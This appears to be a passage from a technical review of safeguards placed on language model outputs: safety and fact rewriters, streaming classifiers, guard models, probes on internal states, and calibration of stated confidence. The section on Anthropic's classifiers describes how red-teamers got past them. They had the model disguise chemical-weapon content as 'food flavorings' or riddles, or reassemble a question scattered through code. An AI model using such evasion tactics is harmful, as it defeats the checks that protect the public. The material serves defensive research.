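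Self-repair did not lower usefulness, but it left 169 of the 426 answers below the passing threshold, including 21 (about 5% of the 426) that ended up worse than before. Programming was the hardest field, where self-repair fixed 46.9% of failures and the dedicated rewriter fixed 93.1%. A language model judged usefulness, so the scores don't show that the rewritten code still ran.

All of these results depend on a scorer that the researchers' own company built, and the scorer's comments also guided the repairs. Scores from its fast and thorough modes correlated only moderately (0.46) on the same answers. Verma and colleagues list their dependence on the scorer as a limitation and call for a study with human judges.

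If the same losses held in ordinary traffic, rewriting only the tenth of answers that fail would lower average usefulness by about a tenth of a point, and the loss would fall entirely on users who received rewritten answers. An operator could reduce the loss by trying self-repair first and sending only the remaining failures to the rewriter, but the experiment did not include that combination.

### Why passing the system's own judge is weak evidence

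Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, built a system with an even higher success rate. It has an assessor, which decides whether an answer is unsafe and which written policies it breaks, and a rewriter, which receives the answer along with those policies. The assessor turns the prompt and answer into a vector *z* of length 1. It represents each policy *p* as a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix *U*ₚ, and computes

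$$e_p = \lVert U_p^{\top} z \rVert^2$$

Each policy score lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the answer points in the directions associated with breaking that policy. A classifier uses a summary of all the policy scores to label the answer safe or unsafe. If the answer is unsafe, the system passes the descriptions of the highest-scoring policies to the rewriter. The assessor then checks the new answer, and after a set number of failed attempts the system sends a standard refusal.

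After one rewrite, the assessor accepted 99.1% of the answers it had flagged. After three, it accepted at least 99.9%.

However, the same assessor's ratings were also used to train the rewriter. The rewriter first generated several versions of each unsafe answer and learned to imitate the one rated safest. In a second stage, it learned to prefer versions rated safe to versions rated unsafe. The 99.1% therefore shows that the rewriter learned to produce answers that this assessor rates safe, which could happen even if the ratings were wrong.

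Suppose that 20 of a rewriter's first 100 attempts are harmful and that the assessor catches 18 of them. It approves the other 82 attempts, including two harmful ones. If the rewriter then learns to produce only answers like those 82, its pass rate approaches 100%, although about one answer in 40 is still harmful. The assessor can't detect the remaining harmful answers because they are all ones it wrongly approves. Choosing the highest-rated of several rewrites could make this worse by favouring whatever the assessor overrates.

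Bei and colleagues also had two outside models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, judge answers after a single rewrite. On a scale from 1 to 4, the rewrites averaged 3.98 for safety, 3.50 for keeping legitimate information and 2.84 for helpfulness. A rewrite counted as good if it scored at least 3 on every criterion that applied, and 76.8% met that standard. With an average of 3.98, only about 1% of the safety ratings could be below 3, so nearly all the failures came from lost information or low helpfulness.

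The outside judges' ratings support the claim that the rewrites are safe, but they also show that about a quarter of the rewrites fell short in ways the assessor doesn't measure. The training still helped, because the same 3-billion-parameter model produced good rewrites only 37.8% of the time without it. Training that model on GPT-4o's rewrites instead raised the figure to 69.9%, a smaller gain than from training on the assessor's selections.

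### Stepping in before the draft is finished

A rewriter works on a finished draft, after the upstream model has already either helped or refused. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared rewriting with SafeCoDe, a method that influences whether the model helps or refuses while it is generating the answer, in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

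The experiments used models that read both images and text. One test pairs the same innocent question with either a safe or a dangerous picture. For example, a request for advice on running faster comes with a photograph of a park or of a cliff edge. The model should help in the first case and refuse or warn in the second. Another test counts how often the model refuses harmless requests that look alarming.

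SafeCoDe runs the model on the real image and on a blurred copy full of random noise, then compares the scores for each possible next word. The difference shows which words depend on what is in the picture. A separate judge model then classifies the request as safe or unsafe in the pictured setting. For roughly the first five tokens, SafeCoDe raises the scores of refusal words if the request is classified as unsafe and lowers them if it is classified as safe. SafeCoDe compares this method with rewriting by GPT-4o, which received the image, the question and the model's finished answer, and was told to keep a safe answer and rewrite an unsafe one.

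| Upstream model | Method | Correct decisions | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | None | 50.8% | 7.3% |
| | GPT-4o rewriter | 66.1% | 7.1% |
| | SafeCoDe | 74.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 53.4% | 23.7% |
| | GPT-4o rewriter | 60.8% | 18.4% |
| | SafeCoDe | 65.0% | 6.3% |

Both models started at about 50% accuracy because they helped almost everyone, whatever the picture showed. Rewriting raised accuracy for both, and SafeCoDe raised it further.

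The widest gap is in Qwen3-VL's needless refusals, possibly because the rewriter, GPT-4o, is instructed to keep safe answers, and a needless refusal is safe. Even with better instructions, GPT-4o would have to answer the question itself, because a refusal contains no answer to rewrite.

GPT-4o made the correct decision more often when rewriting LLaVA's answers (66.1%) than when answering the questions directly (53.3%). Part of the benefit probably comes from asking explicitly whether an answer is safe, which a model doesn't necessarily check when generating a helpful answer.

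SafeCoDe's better results are limited evidence against rewriting in general, because Liu and colleagues designed SafeCoDe themselves and compared it with only one rewriter. A company that receives only finished text cannot use SafeCoDe or other decoding methods.

### Correcting facts against a source

Safety rewriters mostly judge the draft without outside evidence, but a rewriter needs evidence to correct a fact. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for this that many later systems follow. A language model reads the draft and writes search queries that cover each of its claims. The system searches the web for each query and keeps the most relevant passage. It then prompts the model to check whether the passage and the draft imply the same answer to the query. If they don't, it prompts the model again to edit the draft to agree with the passage while changing as little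 as possible.

For example, a draft states that people's noses switch between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. A search finds an article that puts the interval at about two hours, and the editor changes only that figure.

Gao and colleagues measured two things. Attribution is the share of sentences in the new text that the retrieved evidence fully supports. Preservation is how much of the original survives. With *x* for the draft and *y* for the revision, they define it as

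$$\text{Pres}(x, y) = \text{Pres}_{\text{intent}}(x, y) \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x, y)}{\text{length}(x)},\; 0\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if human readers judge that the revision fully keeps the original intent, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

An editor could get a high attribution score by replacing the draft with any page it had found. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two scores, and their system rejected edits that changed more than 50 characters or half the text. They also avoided calling their method fact-checking, because a claim can match its source and still be false. Newer methods, including the one in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), are still compared with RARR.

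Microsoft sells a narrower version of this idea through its Azure cloud service. The developer supplies source documents, and a detector looks for sentences in the answer that the documents don't support. According to Microsoft, each such sentence triggers a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the documents. If nothing in the documents relates to the sentence, the system may delete it. Otherwise, the model rewrites it to match the documents.

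In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an answer gives the latest product as SuperWidget v2.1, the source lists v2.2, and the service changes the answer to match. If the source had been out of date, the service would have replaced a correct number with a wrong one. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported that Microsoft, when it announced the feature, cautioned that it improves reliability but doesn't guarantee accuracy. The detector supports only English.

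Independent measurements of the Azure feature are hard to find, but *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested a similar process built from open models. It used 2,700 answers in which human annotators had marked every passage that the source didn't support. A detector flagged 916 answers, of which 740 were faulty and 176 were clean. It missed another 203 faulty answers, so they never reached the repair stage.

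The system split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a verifier sent 3,014 of these for repair. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three kinds of repair. The first deleted the claim. The second replaced it with the closest passage from the source, or deleted it if the passage failed a check. The third had a model rewrite the claim, and used the second method if the rewrite failed the same check. The check looked for names, dates and numbers that weren't in the source and ran the verifier again.

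One claim stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison." In another case, the replacement failed badly, changing a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere to a sentence about its overwhelming menu.

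Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained anything unsupported.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still faulty (Qwen judge) | Still faulty (Llama judge) | Still faulty (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order. Deleting claims removed the most errors and the most content, and rewriting removed the least of both. The absolute figures are less reliable. Human annotators found faults in only 80.8% of these answers before repair, so every judge was too severe, and Gemma barely distinguished repaired answers from untouched ones.

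The verifier caused much of the damage by sending supported claims for repair. Among the claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations, it caught 85.8% of the unsupported ones, but only 40.1% of the claims it sent for repair were unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers that the detector had wrongly flagged. Not every edit does harm, and the study didn't measure whether the new answers were complete or helpful. Still, a product that works this way will often delete or reword true statements, and fixing that requires a verifier that flags fewer sound claims, not a better rewriter.

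The third method also rewrote fewer claims than its name implies. The model proposed new wording for 1,686 of the 3,014 claims, and only 913 proposals passed the check. The system deleted more than half of the claims even when rewriting was the first option.

### What a rewriter cannot restore

A rewriter can use only what it receives or has already learned. If the upstream model looked up a customer's balance but left it out of the draft, the rewriter has to look up the balance again, leave it out or guess.

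A rewriter's own ability limits how much it can improve answers that depend on general knowledge and reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter Aligner raised GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 0.7%, and its score on a set of school competition mathematics problems by 0.1%. It could make GPT-4's answers more considerate but could do little to improve their mathematics. A rewriter that could supply the missing reasoning could often answer the question itself, so the operator might do better to use it as the upstream model.

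Factual correction is particularly weak at catching omissions. RARR bases its searches on the claims in the draft, and Azure's feature checks the sentences already there. Suppose the bank's assistant correctly states the £45 fee but doesn't mention that the customer's type of account is exempt. Every sentence agrees with the fee schedule, so the corrector finds nothing to fix. Catching the omission would require a different check that starts from the customer's question and works out what a complete answer should contain.

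A rewriter also can't recover where a claim came from if the draft doesn't record it. RARR can find a page that supports the claim, which is useful to a reader, but the upstream model may never have used that page. Verma and colleagues similarly found that rewriting did not improve transparency and accountability scores and sometimes lowered them. They recommend having the upstream model retrieve its sources before it answers, so that there is a real record to cite.

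## What do filters on deployed models catch, and what do they miss?

Filters on the leading models catch most attempts to extract plainly dangerous material, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and the newest ones add little to the cost of running the model. But filters miss some disguised answers, and they have blocked many harmless answers in subjects such as biology and computer security.

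### From a score to a decision

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful outputs but also blocks more harmless ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes a better classifier. The threshold may also need adjusting as traffic changes.

When the score crosses the threshold, the system can send a fixed refusal, ask the upstream model to try again, or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the last option for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier fires, Claude Opus 5 answers instead, because it is less able to help somebody build a biological weapon. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm is less disruptive than it would be with a refusal. Operators can also filter tool calls, and blocking one stops an action.

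### Judging an answer before it is finished

Most chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that waits for the full answer delays everything the user sees. One that checks the text as it appears has only part of the answer to work with, and it can't take back words the user has already read.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a filter for this purpose at Anthropic. After each token, it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold, so what matters is the highest estimate so far:

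$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here *z*_τ is the classifier's raw score after token τ, and σ converts it to a probability. Training on this maximum alone can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues started by scoring each token separately and gradually shifted to the maximum.

Classifiers also have difficulty with harmless openings. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph of ordinary chemistry, and only one goes on to describe how to make a poison. The training labels apply to whole answers, so standard training teaches the classifier that the shared paragraph has a 50% chance of being harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the classifier was most confident of harm, so it could treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at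 a time so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

The software around a classifier can fail too. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version of its classifier, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error made one attacker appear to have broken the classifier completely.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, from July 2026, also have classifiers that can interrupt an answer as the model writes it. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says the system pauses the text while a second check determines whether to block or resume it. If the second check clears the answer, the first classifier's false alarm only briefly delays it.

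### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a model writes a million answers, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and a filter catches 90% of the unsafe answers but wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. The filter stops 900 unsafe answers, misses 100, and blocks 9,990 safe ones. Of the 10,890 answers it blocks, only about one in twelve is unsafe.

With *π* for the share of answers that are unsafe, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

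$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

Unsafe answers are so rare here that the share of blocked answers that are really unsafe depends far more on the false-block rate than on the catch rate. Catching every unsafe answer would raise that share only to one in eleven, while blocking 0.1% of safe answers instead of 1% would raise it to nearly half.

A particular kind of unsafe answer can be even rarer in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test where the new model rewrote the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a filter as good as the one in the example would be right about once in every 130 blocks.

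These proportions bear on whether to block a flagged answer or rewrite it. For each unsafe answer that the example filter catches, it also flags about eleven safe ones. Rewriting preserves some of the value of those eleven, as it did in Verma and colleagues' test, but it may also leave something harmful in the unsafe answer. If *S* is the value that rewriting saves on each safe answer, and *H* is the average harm left in each unsafe one, measured on the same scale, rewriting is the better choice when

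$$11.1\,S > H$$

Rewriting is better suited to rudeness or careless legal advice, and blocking to weapons instructions, where a single leak could do more harm than any amount of convenience would justify. If only flagged answers go to the rewriter, neither method changes the 100 unsafe answers that the filter missed.

Some requests call for a partial answer. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it argued that choosing only between answering and refusing works poorly in biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer can be safe where a detailed one would be dangerous. OpenAI trained the model to give the safer answer. A rewriter could try to make a finished answer safer in the same way, if it can identify which details to remove.

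### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for each kind. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

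Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by prototype filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000+ hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

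An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Those results are for the input and output filters combined. Sharma and colleagues also added the filters one at a time and tested each setup on a sample of the attackers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters, so the output filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the safety training and input filter.

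Further attacks showed that an output filter can miss harmful content when it reads only the answer. Some attackers told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" or to answer in riddles, so the text looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. Others scattered a forbidden question through a computer program and had the model reassemble it. These disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a determined attacker could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

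Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but needed more computation, so they first screened all traffic with a classifier that needed less and passed on only what looked suspicious. False alarms at the first stage use extra computing time but don't block anyone. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that takes the upstream model's internal calculations as input.

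The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious breaches found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
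| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. There were too few breaches to rank the last three systems, since one more would have doubled the final system's rate and put it behind the previous two. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the older design to 0.05% for the final system. They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the improvement look larger.

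Anthropic measured the 0.05% by running the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so false blocks can't exceed 500 per million, compared with 9,990 in the example above. Many of those 500 could still be mistakes, since few people ask for help with weapons of mass destruction.

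### Wider margins for stronger models

Anthropic accepted many more false blocks when it released Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. An attack that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only this band, which is unlikely to do harm.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that also have a legitimate purpose, such as developing exploits. It blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Its classifiers aren't meant to block benign work such as debugging, but sometimes do.

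Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model. These classifiers check both requests and answers, so the results don't show what output filtering does by itself.

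A low average rate of false blocks can hide a higher rate for some users. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of early sessions never switched to the weaker model. But scientists had a different experience. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards disrupted independent tests and that the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

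Making a filter catch more misuse can also make it flag more harmless requests. After Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, according to Anthropic, but they still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

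Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard, invisible to users, against helping to develop frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after criticism and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives. Users can rephrase a question or look elsewhere if they see a block, but they may trust an answer that was silently weakened. A rewriter that doesn't announce its changes creates the same risk.

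OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a similar combination of refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of suspicious use.

In an early test, OpenAI's safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that expert attackers used on six new biology tasks. OpenAI can tolerate some misses because it expects severe harm to require many successful steps. If a filter misses one dangerous answer in ten, and the misses are independent, an attacker who needs ten answers has a one in ten billion chance of getting them all on the first try. The misses aren't independent when the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same method works every time, so both companies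 concentrate on finding such attacks.

Third-party testing suggests that filters still add some protection beyond safety training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without the safeguards around it, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. The best systems on SecureBio's test combine safety training with outside safeguards and refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts.

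### Open guard models

A company that can't build its own filter can download a guard model, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian or Qwen3Guard. Most are language models trained to classify a prompt, or a prompt and its answer, as safe or unsafe.

Researchers usually compare guard models by F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) collects published results for BeaverTails, a benchmark for detecting harmful answers. Llama Guard 2 scored 71.8%, WildGuard 84.4% and BeaverDam 89.9%. Guard models can add 4 to 1,430 milliseconds to each conversation turn.

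A filter with a high F1 score can still be wrong about most of what it blocks in use, because test sets contain a far larger share of harmful examples than ordinary traffic does. The classifier that Khatri and colleagues built caught 81.4% of the harmful items on BeaverTails, and 84.1% of its flags were right. If half the test items are harmful, those figures imply that it wrongly flags about 15% of the safe ones. In traffic with one unsafe answer in a thousand, only about one flag in 190 would then be right. An operator would need to set a much higher threshold for flagging, which would catch fewer unsafe answers.

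Guard models can also rely too heavily on particular words. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to several guards a little at a time. They found that the phrase "credit card details" could dominate the verdict, and that moving it elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict. They attribute this to training that rewards a model only for its final verdict, which it can often get right from a few telling words.

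Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{context, unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{context, safe})$$

LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 on seven tests it wasn't trained on. Its probabilities were also closer to how often it was right, with an average error of 0.0875 compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard.

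The filter flags a text when *s* is above zero, a threshold that assumes safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If one text in a thousand is unsafe, then by Bayes' rule a text is more likely to be unsafe than safe only when *s* exceeds log 999, or about 6.9. An operator who considers misses worse than false blocks can reasonably choose a lower threshold.

### What the impossibility results prove

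Better classifiers can't remove every miss, according to Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that for any language model there is another, about as fast, that produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's. This holds even if the filter reads both the prompt and the answer and runs for longer than the model.

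The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a long computation to solve, and cryptographers generally believe they are possible. The proof also assumes that the filter can't consult the standard used to judge which outputs are harmful. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem matters for outputs whose harm is hard to see, such as a complicated business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain customers.

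A worst-case proof shows that an undetectable harmful model can exist. It doesn't show that any deployed model resembles it. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct for a related theorem, about filtering prompts, may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that security weaknesses often look contrived until somebody exploits them, and cite the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. This is a good argument against promising that a filter will catch everything, but it doesn't help an operator work out whether a filter catches 90% or 99% of the unsafe answers in its own traffic.

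Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a similar limit experimentally in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. Their simplest filter samples several answers to a hostile prompt and returns the one that looks least risky. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmful outputs fell from 42% with one answer to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. With a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the corresponding shares were 24%, 12% and 9%. They conclude that harm levels off above zero however much filtering is applied.

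The evidence for a fixed floor is weaker than that. The larger model's rate was still falling between 16 and 64 answers, and the experiment used keyword rules rather than human judgment to identify harmful outputs. The filter also had to choose one of the model's answers even when all of them were harmful, whereas a deployed filter can refuse. Dutt and colleagues say their results don't mean that existing systems are inevitably unsafe. The experiment does show sharply diminishing returns from choosing among more answers.

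### Reading the model's internal states

Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internals, not just its inputs and outputs. The probe in Anthropic's final system has some of this access. As a model writes, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a score. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

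On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text-reading classifiers. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which is a serious drawback in the subjects where false blocks already do the most damage.

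Internal states can also help a filter avoid needless refusals. A filter that judges only the request may block a question that the upstream model would have refused or answered with a suitable warning. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of models that handle images and text to predict whether the answer itself would be harmful. They counted refusals and warnings as safe, even when the request was harmful. They report that the classifiers protected about as well as existing filters and blocked far fewer harmless requests.

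Khatri and colleagues' classifier also reads internal states. It scored 82.7% on BeaverTails, close to WildGuard, and ran in under a millisecond. But they tested it on only one upstream model, Llama 3.1 8B, and left out prompts designed to evade detection, so its score is little evidence of how well it would catch deliberate attacks.

The impossibility proof for outside filters doesn't guarantee that inside filters will succeed. A company that rents a closed model also can't build inside filters, so it has to rely on the developer's probes or on filters that read the finished text.

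## Can a layer correct how confident an answer sounds?

A rewriting layer can make how confident answers sound better match how often they are right. It seldom shows which answers are wrong, because a draft's wording usually gives little sign of that.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Ranking is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

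Good calibration means that, of 200 answers given with 80% confidence, about 160 are right. With *p* for the stated probability, and *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid p] - p \,\rvert\,\big]$$

This is the average gap between the confidence stated and the accuracy achieved at that level of confidence.

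Yeh and colleagues measured all three properties for five open models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about supplied passages. On average, the models got 56% of the questions right, their answers sounded 84% sure, and the ranking score was 0.50. A reader who relied on the tone of these answers would have trusted them far too much and couldn't have told from it which ones were wrong.

### Maps from an old score to a new one

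The simplest confidence editor replaces the model's stated probability with an adjusted one. To build it, the operator marks past answers right or wrong and fits a curve that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy. The common methods differ in the shape of the curve.

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, *T*. When the score is a single probability that the answer is right, the map is

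$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *σ* turns the result back into a probability. A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. With *T* = 5.4, for example, 99% becomes 70%, 90% becomes 60% and 70% becomes 54%. No value of *T* can move a score from one side of 50% to the other, so this version can't repair a model that is 90% sure and right 40% of the time.

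Platt scaling can, because it adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down:

$$p' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the old score rises. If answers scored at 85% turn out to be right less often than answers scored at 75%, it merges the two groups into one step. It is flexible because it assumes no formula, but a small set of past answers can give it a misleading shape.

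None of these maps changes the answers, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling also keeps the scores in order, as does Platt scaling when *w* is positive. Isotonic regression does too, except that it creates ties. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) applied these three maps and beta calibration to Llama 3.3 70B. The maps reduced calibration error substantially and left task performance unchanged.

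Yeh and colleagues compared methods for recalibrating the confidence that answers convey in words. Platt scaling cut the average calibration error from 0.280 to 0.109, isotonic regression to 0.114, and temperature scaling to 0.127. Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence level from one side of 50% to the other. This may explain part of its higher error, since the models answered only about half of the questions in one of the three test sets correctly.

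### Ninety per cent sure and sixty per cent right

Suppose a model says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. A layer that changes each "90%" to "60%" would make the stated confidence match the accuracy of these answers.

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probability, shows how much that is worth. A right answer at 90% has an error of 0.1, and a wrong one has an error of 0.9, so the score before the repair is

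$$0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$$

Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. For any group of answers that share a stated probability *p* and have accuracy *a*, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

The map removes the first part, 0.09. The remaining 0.24 comes from giving 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones the same score. No map from the old score can reduce it, because any such map gives all 100 answers the same new score.

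Lowering the Brier score below 0.24 requires a new signal. For example, a check might divide the answers into 50 that are right 90% of the time and 50 that are right 30% of the time. There are still 60 right answers, but stating 90% confidence for the first group and 30% for the second lowers the score to 0.15.

### Putting the corrected number into words

The hedging system that Yeh and colleagues built starts and ends with the same measurement.

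Three small language models each rate the draft three times on how sure it sounds, from 0 to 100, judging only the tone. The system summarises the nine ratings as a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. Its mean, *α*/(*α* + *β*), is the typical impression. Its concentration, *α* + *β*, is high when the raters agree. Platt scaling then corrects the mean but leaves the concentration unchanged, because answers marked right or wrong don't show how much readers should agree.

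The next step uses a dictionary of hedging phrases with known strengths. To build it, the researchers had a language model write 20 sentences with each phrase, all making claims that nobody could check, such as that a certain film is good. The three raters scored those sentences, producing up to 180 ratings per phrase. For a new answer, the system picks the 30 phrases with the closest mean ratings, then keeps the five whose full rating distributions fit best. A language model rewrites the draft using those phrases as a guide, and the three raters score the result.

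Another version bases the corrected number on agreement among repeated answers instead of the draft's tone. The upstream model answers the same question 20 times, and the system groups the answers by meaning. The more answers fall into the largest group, the higher the confidence. The table shows results for both versions, averaged over five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters.

| Test | Cut in calibration error, using tone | Cut, using repeated answers | Ranking score of the drafts | After rewriting, using tone | After rewriting, using repeated answers |
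|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 38% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 43% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 40% | 45% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Rewriting based on tone improved calibration a lot but hardly changed ranking, as expected from the 100-answer example. Rewriting based on repeated answers improved both, because a model that answers a question differently each time is more likely to be wrong. This method requires generating 20 answers instead of one, which Yeh and colleagues acknowledge takes significantly more computation.

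Telling the model to hedge when unsure usually did little alone to reduce calibration error. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, the instruction lowered it from 0.427 to 0.394, while the full system with repeated answers lowered it to 0.254. Gemma 4 31B was an exception on MMLU, where the instruction alone roughly halved the error.

Some of the correction is lost when the corrected number is put into words. With repeated answers, the corrected numbers had an average calibration error of 0.060. Over the same models and tests, the average for the rewritten text works out at about 0.146, compared with 0.297 for the drafts. This is a reason to display a percentage in applications that can, although people find probabilities hard to reason with.

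An average improvement can also hide a worse experience with individual answers. Yeh and colleagues measured this with a score for how much a reader's belief would have to change on learning whether the answer was right:

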